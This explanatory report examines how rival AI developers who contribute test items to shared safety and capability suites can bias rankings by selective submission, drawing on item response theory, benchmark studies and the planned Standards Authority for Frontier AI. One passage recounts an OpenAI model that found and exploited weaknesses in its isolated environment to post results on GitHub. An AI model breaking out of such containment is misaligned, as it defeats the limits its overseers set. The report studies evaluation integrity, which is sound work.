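# Strategic test contributions by rival AI developers to shared evaluation suites

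## Shared test suites and the developers who write for them

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems use collections of test cases to compare their products and, increasingly, to judge whether a product is safe to release. An organisation that builds such a collection may ask competing developers to contribute cases, then use the full collection to rank or certify their systems. Each developer then has a reason to submit cases that suit its own system. The results can mislead even if each case is sensible and everyone runs the tests honestly, because the selection of cases can be biased. Researchers have published little on this specific problem. Most of the relevant evidence comes from economic theory, competitions between programs that solve logic problems, and consortia that benchmark computer hardware, and only some of it applies to AI.

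### An example

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would examine the most capable AI models before release, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats, signs of deception and attempts by AI agents to get around their safety restrictions. Hassabis gave no sample test, so the details below are fictional.

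Suppose the body wants to certify that AI agents respect the limits of their permissions, and asks four developers for 100 test cases each. One case might put an agent in a simulated company network, tell it to publish a document, block the ordinary route to the internet, and leave an administrator's password in a file the agent will come across. The agent fails if it uses the password. An *item* is a test case together with its scoring rule, and the *suite* is the 400 items on which the body scores every system. The body is the *organiser*, which assembles the suite, runs it and publishes the results. The four developers are *contributors*, meaning that they supply items to a suite on which their own systems are scored. The *pass mark* is the 88% of items a model has to pass to earn a certificate, whatever its rivals do.

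Suppose one contributor has already written 1,000 items of this kind for internal use. These are its *candidate pool*, all the items it could have submitted, and its model passes 850 of them. If the contributor submits 100 at random, and the other three developers' items are about as hard, the model should pass about 85% of the suite and miss the certificate. But the contributor could instead submit 100 items that it already knows its model passes. If the model behaves the same way when the organiser runs them, it passes those 100 and about 255 of the other 300. That is about 355 out of 400, or 88.75%, which is enough for the same model to earn the certificate.

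This is *selective submission*, which means choosing items from the candidate pool because of how particular systems score on them. A contributor that discards 200 items because their wording is ambiguous is not submitting selectively in this sense, since its choice doesn't depend on scores. An organiser will struggle to tell the difference because it sees only the 100 submitted items, not the 900 held back.

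### Why organisers ask developers at all

The simplest remedy would be to exclude developers, but organisers hesitate because developers see failures that nobody else sees. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed about one of its unreleased models. The model was instructed to post the result of an experiment on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, but it was running in an isolated environment without access to the wider internet. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in the isolation, exploited them and posted the result. OpenAI acknowledged that its existing evaluations had not captured problems of this sort. An outsider could have imagined such a test item (the password example above is similar), but only OpenAI knew that a real model had behaved this way.

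The people who can turn such knowledge into a sound test also mostly work for the companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, former government officials and policy researchers, write that testing talent is the scarcest resource for any new oversight body and has gathered in the private sector.

Developers also hold a stock of finished tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied the benchmarks (published test suites) that 11 AI developers cited when they released models in 2025. They consider it unlikely that those benchmarks reflect everything the developers run internally. Of the benchmarks' authors, 43.9% had an industry affiliation, 39.0% an academic one and 0.4% a government one. Among authors of benchmarks that came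 out in 2025 and that Western developers cited, the industry share was 64.5%. "Industry" includes companies that build no frontier models, so these figures overstate the developers' role. Still, an organiser that excluded industry authors would turn away a large share of the people who now write benchmarks.

Hard items are also expensive to write, and organisers need a steady supply of them. Hassabis wants the tests updated perhaps every quarter at first, with worn-out benchmarks retired. Under his plan, the standards body would at first develop its tests "in consultation with Frontier Labs" and only "eventually" be able to write secret tests without them. Consultation could involve much less than labs handing over finished items, but a new body with a quarterly deadline and few test writers of its own would find such items hard to refuse.

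### The conflict of interest

The qualities that make a developer a useful contributor also let it bias the suite in its favor. A company that knows where its model fails can withhold items that would expose those failures. If its rivals' models are on sale, it can also run all the candidate items on them and look for ones that its own model passes and theirs fail. The stakes could be high because, under Hassabis's plan, the tests would start out voluntary, but once they were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

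Most of the public argument about conflicts of interest in AI testing concerns money. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry-funded evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them. Selective submission does not require financial dependence. An organiser with secure public funding and incorruptible staff will still publish skewed scores if the items it receives are skewed. A board with more independent members than industry ones does not help much unless somebody on it examines where the items came from.

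The three authors' own remedy comes closer to addressing the problem. They want only neutral, non-industry money to pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and industry money to go into shared testing tools, for instance through the engineering consortium MLCommons. They discuss funding but not donated test items. Yet in practice, test items determine what "tested" means, so a developer that donates one is contributing in kind to the process that the authors want to keep free of company money.

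### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The issue became practical in the autumn of 2026 because three of the leading developers began to set up their own standards body.

Hassabis modelled his proposed AI watchdog on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The AI watchdog would also get most of its funding from industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he hoped the watchdog would be operating before the end of the year.

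FINRA can label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year it had this power. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that advises on securities litigation. SLCG counted at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label. This is evidence that FINRA is lenient towards the firms that fund it, though SLCG is an interested party. It doesn't bear directly on test items, because the complaint is that FINRA failed to act on public information, and a suite's organiser may not have the information at all.

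Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a standards body under federal oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

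李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account of the Authority's intended work, based on The Information's reporting. The Authority would support third-party testing before a model's release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also spell out how laboratories should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments, set qualifications for independent auditors, and choose the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment.

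The working group had not decided whether the Authority would run tests itself, or how it would divide the work with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already does some of this testing. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add further tests to its programme. Membership of the Authority was also undecided, and Stan noted that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The most detailed accounts of the plan still date from that September. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, with limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

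The September accounts don't establish who would write the test items. That probably depends on whether the Authority runs tests itself, which is also undecided. If it does, it will need a suite, and its three founders are the nearest suppliers. If it only sets standards and accredits auditors, the auditors will need suites and may well turn to the same companies for them. Either way, some developers could face a test to which they contributed nothing. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably stay outside the first round of assessments but could come under the Authority's standards later if their models become capable enough. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and says the dispute is about who writes the rules and who gets to take part. He was writing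 about rules in general, but his complaint applies at least as strongly to test items, which are much harder for outsiders to inspect than published rules.

### Three neighbouring practices

Selective submission is easy to confuse with other ways of getting a better score than a system deserves, and the remedies differ.

The best known of these is training on the test. Baack and colleagues distinguish a milder form, in which developers use their knowledge of what the tests look like to optimise a model, from a more severe one, in which the test's contents go into the training data. Both change the model but not the suite. Organisers respond by keeping items secret or replacing them often. Secrecy does not prevent selective submission, because contributors know their own items, and selective submission works even if the model was never trained on them. A contributor can also do both, by training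 on the items it has submitted. Organisers may find it hard to tell which has happened, because in both cases the model does better on the contributor's items than on new items of the same kind.

A developer can also enter many private variants of a system and publish only the best score. The test items stay fixed, and the gain comes from chance. Suppose ten variants are equally good, but their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best score will then be, on average, about three points above the variants' true level. An organiser can stop this by limiting the number of entries or publishing every result, but neither rule prevents a contributor from entering one system and choosing test items that favour it.

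Developers can also report selectively, by running many tests and publishing the flattering results. The study by Baack and colleagues indicates how much room they have to do this. The team went through the announcements of 139 model releases in 2025 and recorded every benchmark that the developers mentioned, 231 in all. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. The most widely used, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most widely used in only 16.0%. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks that it had created itself. Anyone comparing two companies' models will often find few scores in common.

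These figures are consistent with companies showing only their good results, but they do not prove it. The team recorded which benchmarks the developers showed, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the missing scores were worse. Part of the pattern has innocent explanations. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, too late for the year's earlier releases, and a model built for images needs different tests from one built for code. The team also excluded model cards, the technical documents that accompany many releases, where a developer may report results that its announcement omits.

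A shared suite is a good way to prevent selective reporting, however widespread the practice is. The organiser scores every system on every item and publishes all the results, so no developer can hide a weak one. But a developer that also contributes items still chooses which ones to send, and it can do so after running them privately on its own model and its rivals'.

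## When a test item favours one system

If a developer's model outscores a rival's on the developer's own items, the items may favour that model, or the model may be better. Exam designers face the same ambiguity. Suppose a mathematics exam includes a question about cricket scores, and pupils in India do better on it than pupils in Norway. The Indian pupils may be better at mathematics, or they may know the rules of cricket. To find out, an exam designer compares Indian and Norwegian pupils who are equally good at mathematics. If their chances of answering correctly still differ, the question shows *differential item functioning*.

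The same comparison defines a *favoured item* as an item that one system is more likely to pass than another system equal in the ability the suite measures. The definition doesn't depend on the contributor's motives, so a developer can submit a favoured item by accident, or try to submit one and fail.

### The item response formula

Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many modern exams, gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, both on the same scale. In its two-parameter version, the probability that system *i* passes item *j* is

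$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the system's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is the item's discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies such curves to language models. When an item's curve is nearly flat, even some very able models fail it.

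Favouring needs one more term. Let *g* be the group a system belongs to, for instance all the models from one developer, and let $d_{jg}$ be the extra difficulty that item *j* has for that group:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j-d_{jg})}}$$

If $d_{jg}$ is the same for every group, the item favours none of them. Suppose systems A and B both have an ability of 1, and an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5. Each system should pass it 50% of the time. If the item is 0.8 harder for models from B's developer, B's chance drops to about 23% while A's stays at 50%.

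### Bias or a real difference in ability

B would also have a 23% chance if the item were neutral and B's ability were 0.2 instead of 1. The results on this item would look the same in both cases, so the organiser has to compare them with results on other items.

A low score across the whole suite could mean that B is weak or that the suite is slanted against it. If B's ability rises by some amount and every item becomes harder for B by the same amount, the formula's predictions don't change. To choose between the two explanations, an organiser therefore needs information beyond the scores, such as a set of items that everyone accepts as neutral.

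*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) faced a version of this problem when comparing translations of the same benchmark. A standard analysis of differential item functioning first has to match groups on ability, which is ill-defined when the test's language itself changes how well models perform overall. The same problem arises when comparing developers, because a company's training data and methods affect both its models' ability and which kinds of item are familiar to them.

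Whether an item is biased also depends on what the suite is meant to measure. Suppose B reasons well in English but badly in Swahili. In a suite meant to measure arithmetic, a sum worded in Swahili unfairly favours A. In a suite for customer service in East Africa, the same item is fair because Swahili is part of the ability being tested. An organiser should therefore write down what the suite is meant to measure before seeing any items. If the organiser writes only "safety", contributors can argue that whatever their models do well is part of safety.

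Few people have applied this definition to AI developers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a 2025 review, describes the search for differential item functioning across model families as "still nascent". Statistical tests for it exist, but most evidence on whether test items favour particular AI systems comes from less direct comparisons.

### Some hard cases

A contributor that sells mostly to banks, and has tuned its model on their work, might draw test items from its customers' requests. These items would probably favour its model in a suite about software engineering in general, even though each is a real task, but they would be fair in a suite about banking software. Customers may also have learned to phrase requests in ways that the contributor's model handles well, which would bias either suite.

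Items from an unusual source don't always favour one system, though. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared tasks built from real-world records with tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. The benchmark tasks were harder by 10.7 percentage points on average, but the 25 tested entries ranked in almost the same order on both kinds (the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.99). In the formula, the source changed $b_j$ but barely changed $d_{jg}$. An organiser therefore can't infer that a contributor's items favour one system just because they are harder than the rest. Neither source was a competitor in the ranking, so this doesn't show that rival developers' items would be equally harmless.

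An item may also require a particular vendor's tool format, meaning the exact syntax in which a model calls a program or edits a file. This is a fair requirement if the suite is meant to measure how well models work inside that vendor's product. But if the suite is meant to measure whether a model can repair software, the item is biased against models that can work out the repair but get the syntax wrong. On safety items, an unfamiliar format can instead favour other vendors' models. In the earlier password example, an agent that can't operate the file tool passes because it never finds the password.

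Letting each model use its own preferred tools avoids the problem of unfamiliar syntax, but the score then measures the model and its tools together. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, pairs each of 12 models with one harness, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, passing 58% of its runs in Claude Code, a harness from the model's developer, Anthropic. That score is a fair measure of the combined product, but it can't show how much of the lead comes from the model.

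The hardest case is an item that a contributor kept because a rival failed it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes two models of equal ability that each solve half of all tasks. If the test includes only tasks that A solves and B fails, A looks far better. Whether these items favour A depends on why B failed them. If the models have different strengths, B will keep failing the items, and they do favour A. If B was unlucky, both models will pass about half of the items on a fresh run, and the items are neutral. If B were instead the weaker model, it could fail many fair items. A contributor that selects items by a rival's failures will collect some of each kind, and nobody can tell them apart by reading them.

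### Tests written by a competing model

Developers increasingly use language models to draft test items, and a model may later take a test it helped write. Two research groups have measured whether this gives the model an advantage.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. Most of the team worked at Google, which develops Gemini. Each model wrote 200 texts per language, all three translated them, and the model that wrote the texts graded the translations. The team ranked the three models from first to third on each text and averaged the ranks. Each model had the best average rank on the test it wrote and graded. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own test and 1.78, the worst of the three, on GPT-4.1's.

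Part of this comes from the grading. To separate the two effects, the team scored the translations with an independent quality metric instead of having the models grade them. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests.

| Model | Wrote the texts only | Wrote the texts and graded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
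| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

For a shared suite, the middle column applies if the organiser does the scoring. The right-hand column applies if a contributor's scoring rule uses the contributor's own model as the judge, which the organiser can forbid.

Xu and colleagues traced the writing bias to two causes. First, when a model wrote a text together with a reference translation, it tended to produce text that was easier for it to translate. Second, the models fell into repetitive patterns of their own. About 22% of Gemini's texts were so repetitive that the team classed them as degenerate, against 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's, and models translated their own degenerate texts better than the other models did. These problems arise in languages the models write poorly. In widely used languages, all three translated almost perfectly and the bias was hard to measure, so the figures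 may overstate the bias in an English-language suite.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to write tests of mathematics and of language understanding. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the group's average on the same test. They measured self-bias by subtracting a model's ratio on a respected human-written test from its ratio on its own test. A model that scored 20% above the group's average on its own test but 10% above it on the human one would have a self-bias of 0.10. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

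Most of the bias came from wrong answer keys. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and the mistake is then scored as correct. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics to this, 18% to the choice of topics and 15% to the style of the wording. In language understanding, wrong keys accounted for 80%. The split is approximate, partly because another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, stood in for the human annotators. But it suggests that an organiser could remove much of this bias by having someone else check the answers. The preference for topics the model is good at would remain, and that is the part a developer could exploit deliberately.

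### Filtering items against named models

Benchmark authors often discard items that current models can solve, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. This is also selective submission, even though the only aim is to make the test hard.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the side effects on an earlier generation of language models. They took four existing test sets and 18 models. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions and removed the questions that the classifiers answered correctly. All 18 models then took each of the reduced tests. When a model took the test filtered with its own pretrained version, it usually fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. Strong filters also narrowed the gaps between scores,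 so a few answers could change the ranking. On one test set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Human annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate share of the remaining questions.

Those models were tiny by current standards, so the effects may differ in size for current models, though probably not in direction, because removing the items one model answers correctly lowers that model's score most.

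The best-known recent example is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Its submission system tested each proposed question on several leading models before human review (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025). It used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 for every question, and added two more OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1-preview, for questions without images. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions that the models had failed to answer correctly went on to human review.

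Wohnig and colleagues argue that this unfairly penalises the filter models and gives any newcomer an artificial advantage. The scores published with the exam support their argument less clearly than one might expect.

| Model | Used as a filter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
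| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

The two highest-scoring models weren't used as filters, but they were tested only on the text questions and may have been better models anyway. Grok 2 wasn't used as a filter either, and it scored lower than three models that were. The filter models scored above zero partly because their answers vary between runs, so they got some questions right that they had previously got wrong. Readers can't work out the size of the penalty from the table, because nobody knows how the same models would have ranked on the questions before filtering. The organisers could find out by testing all the models on a random sample of the original submissions.

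*APEX-Accounting* (2026) still selected tasks by how badly particular models did on them. It started with 599 candidate tasks, arranged in groups called "worlds", and kept the worlds on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst on average. Using models from three companies spreads the disadvantage among those three, but other companies' models still don't share it.

Developers sometimes choose test items in a way that puts their own models at a disadvantage. When OpenAI built FrontierScience, a set of difficult science problems, it discarded or revised problems that its internal models could solve. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) say they expect this to bias the evaluation against those models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad-style problems, scoring 77% to Gemini 3 Pro's 76%.

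A contributor to a shared suite could filter its items against its rivals' models, keeping only those the models often get wrong. It could then truthfully tell the organiser that it had kept only items that are hard for leading models, which is what careful benchmark authors do. The organiser should ask which models the contributor used for filtering, and whether its own was among them.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

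In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. This is the closest thing to a trial of rival-written test items on real systems, but the companies did not combine their tests into one suite, and no certificate depended on the results.

OpenAI (2025) warned against treating its results as an exact comparison, because it knew its own models much better and had different access to them. One of its tests checked whether a model keeps to its operator's instructions when a user tries to talk it out of them. People hired to attack OpenAI's models had found conversations that worked against specific versions, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both did better than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI said this was to be expected, because the conversations targeted its own models' weaknesses and Claude might have others that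 the test didn't touch. It added that Claude had also done well on its other tests of this ability, so the result probably reflects some real skill as well as the choice of conversations.

OpenAI left out its tests involving developer messages, a layer of instructions between the company's and the user's, because it and Anthropic structure those messages differently. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic didn't test o3-pro because its tools didn't support the interface the model required, and that the exercise was not meant as a like-for-like comparison.

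When asked factual questions without browsing, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made up more answers. A scoring rule that counts only correct answers would favour models that guess, while one that counts only false statements would favour models that refuse. Either rule could pass for a measure of honesty or reliability, so a contributor that knew how its model tended to respond could choose the rule that favoured that model. Automatic grading also introduced errors. In one test of resistance to manipulation, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for these errors.

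Neither company seems to have written these tests to beat the other. The tests were slanted because each company had spent months probing its own models for flaws. Tests made that way tend to be hard for their author's models, so a contributor to a ranked suite would want to withhold them.

### Laboratory-written tests on which a rival came first

Developers sometimes publish benchmarks on which competitors beat them. OpenAI's GDPval tests whether models can do professional work, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, in 44 occupations. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare unlabelled work by models and human professionals on 220 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the human in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI had run Claude through Anthropic's interface so that the model could use its file-creation features.

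Some features of the design left OpenAI little room to tilt the test. A fixed rule based on economic output and wages determined which occupations it covered, and outside professionals wrote the tasks. *PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI's test of whether AI can replicate published AI research, has a similar safeguard, because the researchers who wrote each original paper helped to check its scoring rubric.

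A sufficiently better rival can win even on items that favour the benchmark developer's own model, so its victory doesn't prove that the benchmark is neutral. In GDPval, GPT-5 did better on text-only tasks, while Claude did better on formatted documents and slides. A version with more text-only tasks might have put OpenAI first, and it isn't obvious which mix would best represent professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the expert graders may also have recognised some models by their style.

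These cases show that a developer's benchmark does not always put its own model on top. They provide little evidence of how often it does, and there may be no systematic count. A useful count would have to cover every benchmark a laboratory released, including those it never advertised. It would also need to compare the rank of the laboratory's model on each benchmark with its rank on outsiders' tests of the same ability, since the best model should come first on a fair benchmark no matter who wrote it.

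## What selective submission does to the scores

Selective submission can give two equally good systems very different scores, and it can also hide real differences between systems that are not equally good. A small example shows both effects.

### Two systems and 1,000 candidate items

Suppose systems A and B each pass 60% of a candidate pool of 1,000 items. Their errors are independent, so knowing that A failed an item doesn't help anyone predict whether B did. The pool then divides like this:

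| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 360 | 240 |
| A fails | 240 | 160 |

A's developer runs both systems on the whole pool and submits 100 of the 240 items that only A passes. The organiser adds 100 neutral items, on which each system scores 60%, as it did on the pool. If both systems repeat their earlier results on the submitted items, A passes 160 of the 200 items (80%) and B passes 60 (30%), although they are equally able and every item may be sensible.

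If both developers submit this way, the suite contains 100 items that only A passes and 100 that only B passes, so each system scores 50%. They tie whether they are equally good or A is much better. If A passes 70% of the pool and B passes 50%, there are 350 items that only A passes and 150 that only B passes. Each developer can still find 100 to submit, so each system still scores 50%. The suite has lost its *informativeness*, meaning how much a reader can learn from the scores about the systems' true abilities. The scores depend only on how many items each developer may submit. With a quota of 150 for A and 50 for B, A would score 75% and B 25%.

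The scores regain some information if the quotas are larger than the developers' stocks of suitable items. If each developer had to submit 300 items, B's developer would use up its 150 suitable ones and might fill the remaining places with items that both systems pass. A would then score 75% and B 50%. But developers can write more suitable items, so a large quota gives only limited protection.

The assumption of independent errors matters less than it may seem. If A and B shared more failures and passed the same 500 items, each developer would still have 100 items that only its own system passed.

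A contributor also needs far fewer than 100 items to change a close ranking. Let $s$ be the share of the suite made up of items that only A passes, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the two systems' pass rates on the rest. A's lead is

$$S_A - S_B = s + (1-s)(p_A - p_B)$$

If A is 20 percentage points worse than B, the two tie when such items make up a sixth of the suite, and 34 of them in a suite of 200 would put A ahead. If A is only one point worse, two are enough to put it ahead.

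Real rankings contain many small gaps, and changing the set of test items can reverse them. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) used item-by-item results from five benchmarks. It used the models of half the companies to identify the items that least favoured particular model families, then rescored the other half's models on those items. In four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs of models that came from different families and had scored within one point of each other swapped places. That was 17 to 29 percentage points more than random selections of the same size typically produced. These items were not chosen to help a particular model, so a contributor who chose items for that purpose could presumably have a larger effect.

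*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that comes closer to deliberate selection. It compared descendants of two model families, Llama and Qwen, that were nearly tied on two benchmarks. Researchers found two features of questions that predicted which family would do better, and used them to sort questions they had held back. Depending on which questions they kept, one family or the other led by six to eleven points. A developer could use the same method to choose the kinds of questions that suit its model, without running a rival's model on each one.

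### Results that change between runs

So far both systems have repeated their earlier results exactly, which real models often don't. Suppose instead that each result has a 70% chance of repeating on a fresh run, and that otherwise the system has a 60% chance of passing, as on any other item. On the 100 items that A's developer chose, the pass rates become

$$A: 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.88 \qquad B: 0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$$

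Together with the 100 neutral items, this gives A 74% and B 39%, so A's lead has fallen from 50 points to 35. Any change had to reduce the lead, because A had passed every chosen item and B had failed every one.

The same thing, which statisticians call the winner's curse, happens when people pick the best model from a noisy ranking. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked models on one half and scored them again on the other. The top model's score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average.

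Noise also restores part of the true gap when both developers select. If A's true pass rate is 70% and B's is 50%, and 30% of results are redrawn at those rates, A scores 56% and B scores 50% instead of tying, so A's true lead of 20 points appears as six.

The assumed repeat rate of 70% is realistic for at least one system. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computer interfaces, ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks. In one mode, it passed 52.5% of the tasks in each run, but 17.3% of the tasks changed result between runs. Two unrelated runs with that pass rate would disagree on about half the tasks, so the repeat rate, in the example's terms, was about 65%.

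Consistency between runs varies widely across other tests. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which asks models to operate particle physics software, 82.5% of model-task combinations had the same result in all five runs. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of models that use a scientific simulator, GPT-5.1 was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 41% of items over four runs. Neither percentage is a repeat rate in the example's sense, because results can also agree by chance. Still, the 41% figure suggests that a single run can be a poor guide to which items favour a system.

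A contributor can filter out much of the noise by running each item several times. Suppose that, for each system, 70% of items always give the same result and the other 30% give a new random result on each run. If A's developer keeps only items that A passes three times and B fails three times, about 145 of the 1,000 qualify. On the next run, A passes about 95% of those and B about 4%. If the suite contains 100 of them and 100 neutral items, A scores 77% and B 32%, which recovers most of the lead that A lost to noise.

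### Why the advantage shrinks with new versions

A's developer chose its items using particular versions of A and B. Some of the differences it found will last, such as B's weakness with a certain tool format, but others will be quirks of one version. When B's developer retrains the model, B will pass some of the items it used to fail, even if it is no better overall, and A's next version will fail some of the items that A used to pass. Running the old versions repeatedly doesn't separate the quirks from the lasting differences, because a quirk can be stable within one version and disappear in the next.

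Nobody seems to have directly measured how quickly the advantage fades in a suite with rival contributors. Li's experiments come closest. Li used stored results from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, to simulate panels of models whose answers decided which tasks to keep. A task stayed if fewer than half of the panel solved it. To measure what a model lost by being on the panel, Li compared its score with the score it would have had if an outside model had taken its place.

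On panels of eight, members lost about four points on the answers used for the selection and 1.24 points on their answers to the same tasks in a different prompt format. Across different panel sizes, the loss in the new format was 31% to 34% of the loss in the original format. When one model line supplied half of an eight-member panel, models from that line that hadn't taken part also scored 0.66 points lower than they would have with a more mixed panel.

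Li's panels put their own members at a disadvantage, while a self-interested contributor would favor its own system. The example uses only the share of the effect that survives. If a third of it also survived a change of model version, A would score about 67% and B 50%, which is still a big lead for a system that is no better. This calculation is only illustrative, because a new version may change a model's answers more or less than a new prompt format does.

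The size of the original effect won't carry over either, because large panels dilute each member's influence. In Li's simulations, the loss from a model's own vote fell from 4.07 points with eight models to 0.39 with 96. This dilution doesn't occur when a contributor looks only at its own model and one rival.

The advantage fades, so contributors gain most when the items are new. The quarterly updates Hassabis proposed would keep models from learning the tests, but each update would also let contributors select items against the latest models.

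### When selected evidence is more informative than random evidence

A reader who knows that someone has selected the evidence can allow for the selection, and sometimes learns more than from a random sample. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) worked out when this happens by comparing the highest results from a large sample with the same number of results taken at random. The University of Copenhagen's summary of their work, *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, illustrates the problem with the question of whether an examiner learns more by asking questions at random or by letting the candidate choose them from a longer list.

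The answer depends on how the results vary. Let $\theta$ be the candidate's true quality, $F(x|\theta)$ the probability of a result no higher than $x$, and $f(x|\theta)$ the corresponding density. The ratio $f/F$ is the *reverse hazard rate*. For a higher quality $\theta_H$ and a lower one $\theta_L$, consider

$$\frac{f(x|\theta_H)/F(x|\theta_H)}{f(x|\theta_L)/F(x|\theta_L)}$$

If this expression rises with $x$ for every such pair, the reverse hazard rate is *log-supermodular*, and selection always helps the reader. If it falls with $x$ for every pair, the rate is *log-submodular*, and selection always harms the reader. Many distributions meet neither condition, and then whether selection helps or harms the reader depends on the decision the reader has to make.

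*Discussion of "Strategic Sample Selection"* (Kirkegaard, 2017) explains a draft of the paper in terms of the spread of the noise. In the earlier example, a developer publishes the best of ten scores with normally distributed errors. That score is about three points too high on average, but its standard deviation is only about 1.2 points, compared with two for a single score. A reader who knows it is the best of ten can subtract the three points and get a more precise estimate than one randomly chosen score would give. If the noise has a long upper tail, the best of ten is often an extreme outlier, and selection makes the estimate worse.

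This favourable result mostly doesn't carry over to AI test suites. It requires the reader to know how many results the candidate chose from, but an organiser that receives 100 items usually can't tell whether the pool held 200 or 20,000. Test items are also often pass or fail. Kirkegaard pointed out that when results equal quality plus noise and the noise has fixed limits, neither kind of sample is better for every reader. In the example, A's developer can find 100 items that A passes and B fails whether A's true pass rate is 30% or 90%. A reader therefore learns almost nothing about A from a perfect score on those items, even if they understand exactly how the developer chose them. Di Tillio and colleagues' result for normally distributed noise would fit better if items had graded scores with no ceiling.

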